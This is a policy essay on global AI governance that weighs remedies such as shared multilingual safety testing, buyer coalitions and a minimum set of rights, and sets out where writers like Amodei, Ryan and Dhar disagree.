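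Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, is more optimistic and regards the many overlapping forums as a resilient form of shared governance. Having several forums may keep some cooperation going when one fails. Adams and colleagues worry that countries might make their technical systems compatible before they agree on any common protection for people. Data and models would then cross borders easily, while a person harmed by a foreign system would still have nowhere to complain.

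### Four remedies

The main proposals deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | Helps most with | Effect on frontier developers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider membership | Lack of a say in global rules | Strong only if their home governments agree | Slow, and a seat does not guarantee influence |
| Shared testing | Failures in local languages and settings | Reveals problems but cannot force changes | Needs access to models |
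| South-South bargaining | Weak position as buyers | Moderate, through contracts and market access | Members have different interests |
| Minimum set of rights | Harm from the use of AI | Small | Needs courts and regulators |

Ryan proposes a UN process on verifying the safety of frontier AI, and wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set standards for testing and reporting. Under the proposal, a body with broad legitimacy would eventually certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would be a large transfer of power. The United States voted against even the UN's scientific panel, so it is unlikely to accept such a body soon. Giving exposed countries a role in setting the tests would be much easier.

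Shared testing has the best evidence behind it. Singapore ran the models in the safety institutes' joint test, so Kenya's institute could contribute its knowledge of Swahili without buying large computers. The test needed human reviewers because an AI judge's assessments differed from theirs in 15% of cases in Telugu and nearly 19% in Japanese.

Local researchers can also fix some of the failures with limited data and computing power. Azime and colleagues used their African data to train small filters that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully selected examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unselected ones. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) offers a plan for students and early-career researchers with little computing power. These methods work best with open-weight models, which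 local teams can change. With a closed model, they can add a filter around it or report the problem to the developer.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests a common global framework for evaluating frontier models as one result of the UN Dialogue. The Dialogue has little time to agree on one, because its current mandate covers only one more session, in May 2027. A Chinese state research academy launched a separate initiative in July 2026 to pool testing resources. If the two efforts develop incompatible methods, poorer countries could face the same split in testing that they face in standards.

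South-South bargaining relies on buyers acting together. Opp recommends coalitions of countries that adopt AI rather than build it, and Adams and colleagues want countries in the South to negotiate how their rules fit with global standards instead of importing those standards. For example, a group of African governments could refuse to buy any model that lacks safety results in their main languages. That would address the lack of bargaining power that Vilas Dhar blames for weak rules. But the governments compete for investment, and a supplier could offer one of them a better deal to leave the group.

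A minimum set of rights would give people the same basic protection wherever they live. Adams and colleagues list transparency, oversight, redress, non-discrimination, protection for workers, environmental accountability, disclosure of government AI and meaningful participation. Countries could add their own priorities. Some rights, such as disclosure, are cheap to provide, but redress requires working courts or regulators. The list would itself be a global standard, so it would raise the same complaint about concentrated standard-setting unless poorer countries helped to write it.

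*What should be internationalised in AI governance?* proposes deciding which problems need international rules by looking for effects that cross borders, companies that can move to places with weaker rules, large differences in governments' capacity, and a need for systems to work together. The effects of AI help with biological weapons clearly cross borders, so national rules in a few countries are not enough. AI's poor safety in Hausa is largely a problem of capacity, which shared testing could ease. A wrongly refused welfare payment mostly needs national law and a local office that can correct it.

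### What the two sides disagree about

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the writers are discussing different risks. Amodei is mainly concerned with four extreme dangers, while Okolo and Raji mostly write about dependence, exclusion and systems that fit local conditions badly. A person could support letting a small group set standards for the extreme dangers but oppose it for these other problems. Ryan welcomes Amodei's call for binding tests, and Amodei hopes that every country will eventually join his coalition.

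Amodei and Ryan disagree about when other countries should take part. Amodei would let them join once they met the coalition's standards, whereas Ryan wants the most exposed countries to help set standards from the start. The choice depends on how long wider participation would delay the first binding tests and how hard the standards would be to change later, both of which are uncertain. Better tests would be worth a delay of a few months, but a ten-year delay would defeat their purpose.

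The sides also disagree about how much to trust the governments of the countries where AI developers are based. If the United States and China used their power over AI companies only to reduce shared dangers, outsiders would have less reason to demand a formal role. Amodei's coalition and the one Scher and colleagues propose both need powerful governments to behave roughly this way. Critics expect those governments to favour their own companies, citizens and armies, and the events of June 2026 give some support to that view.

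Finally, Amodei and Dhar disagree about whether having a say in the rules matters for its own sake. Suppose a small group wrote standards that protected people in Lagos as well as people in London. On Amodei's main argument, which is about safety, the group would have succeeded. Dhar insists that participation must mean more than being consulted after others have finished the design, so better test results in Yoruba would not answer that objection.
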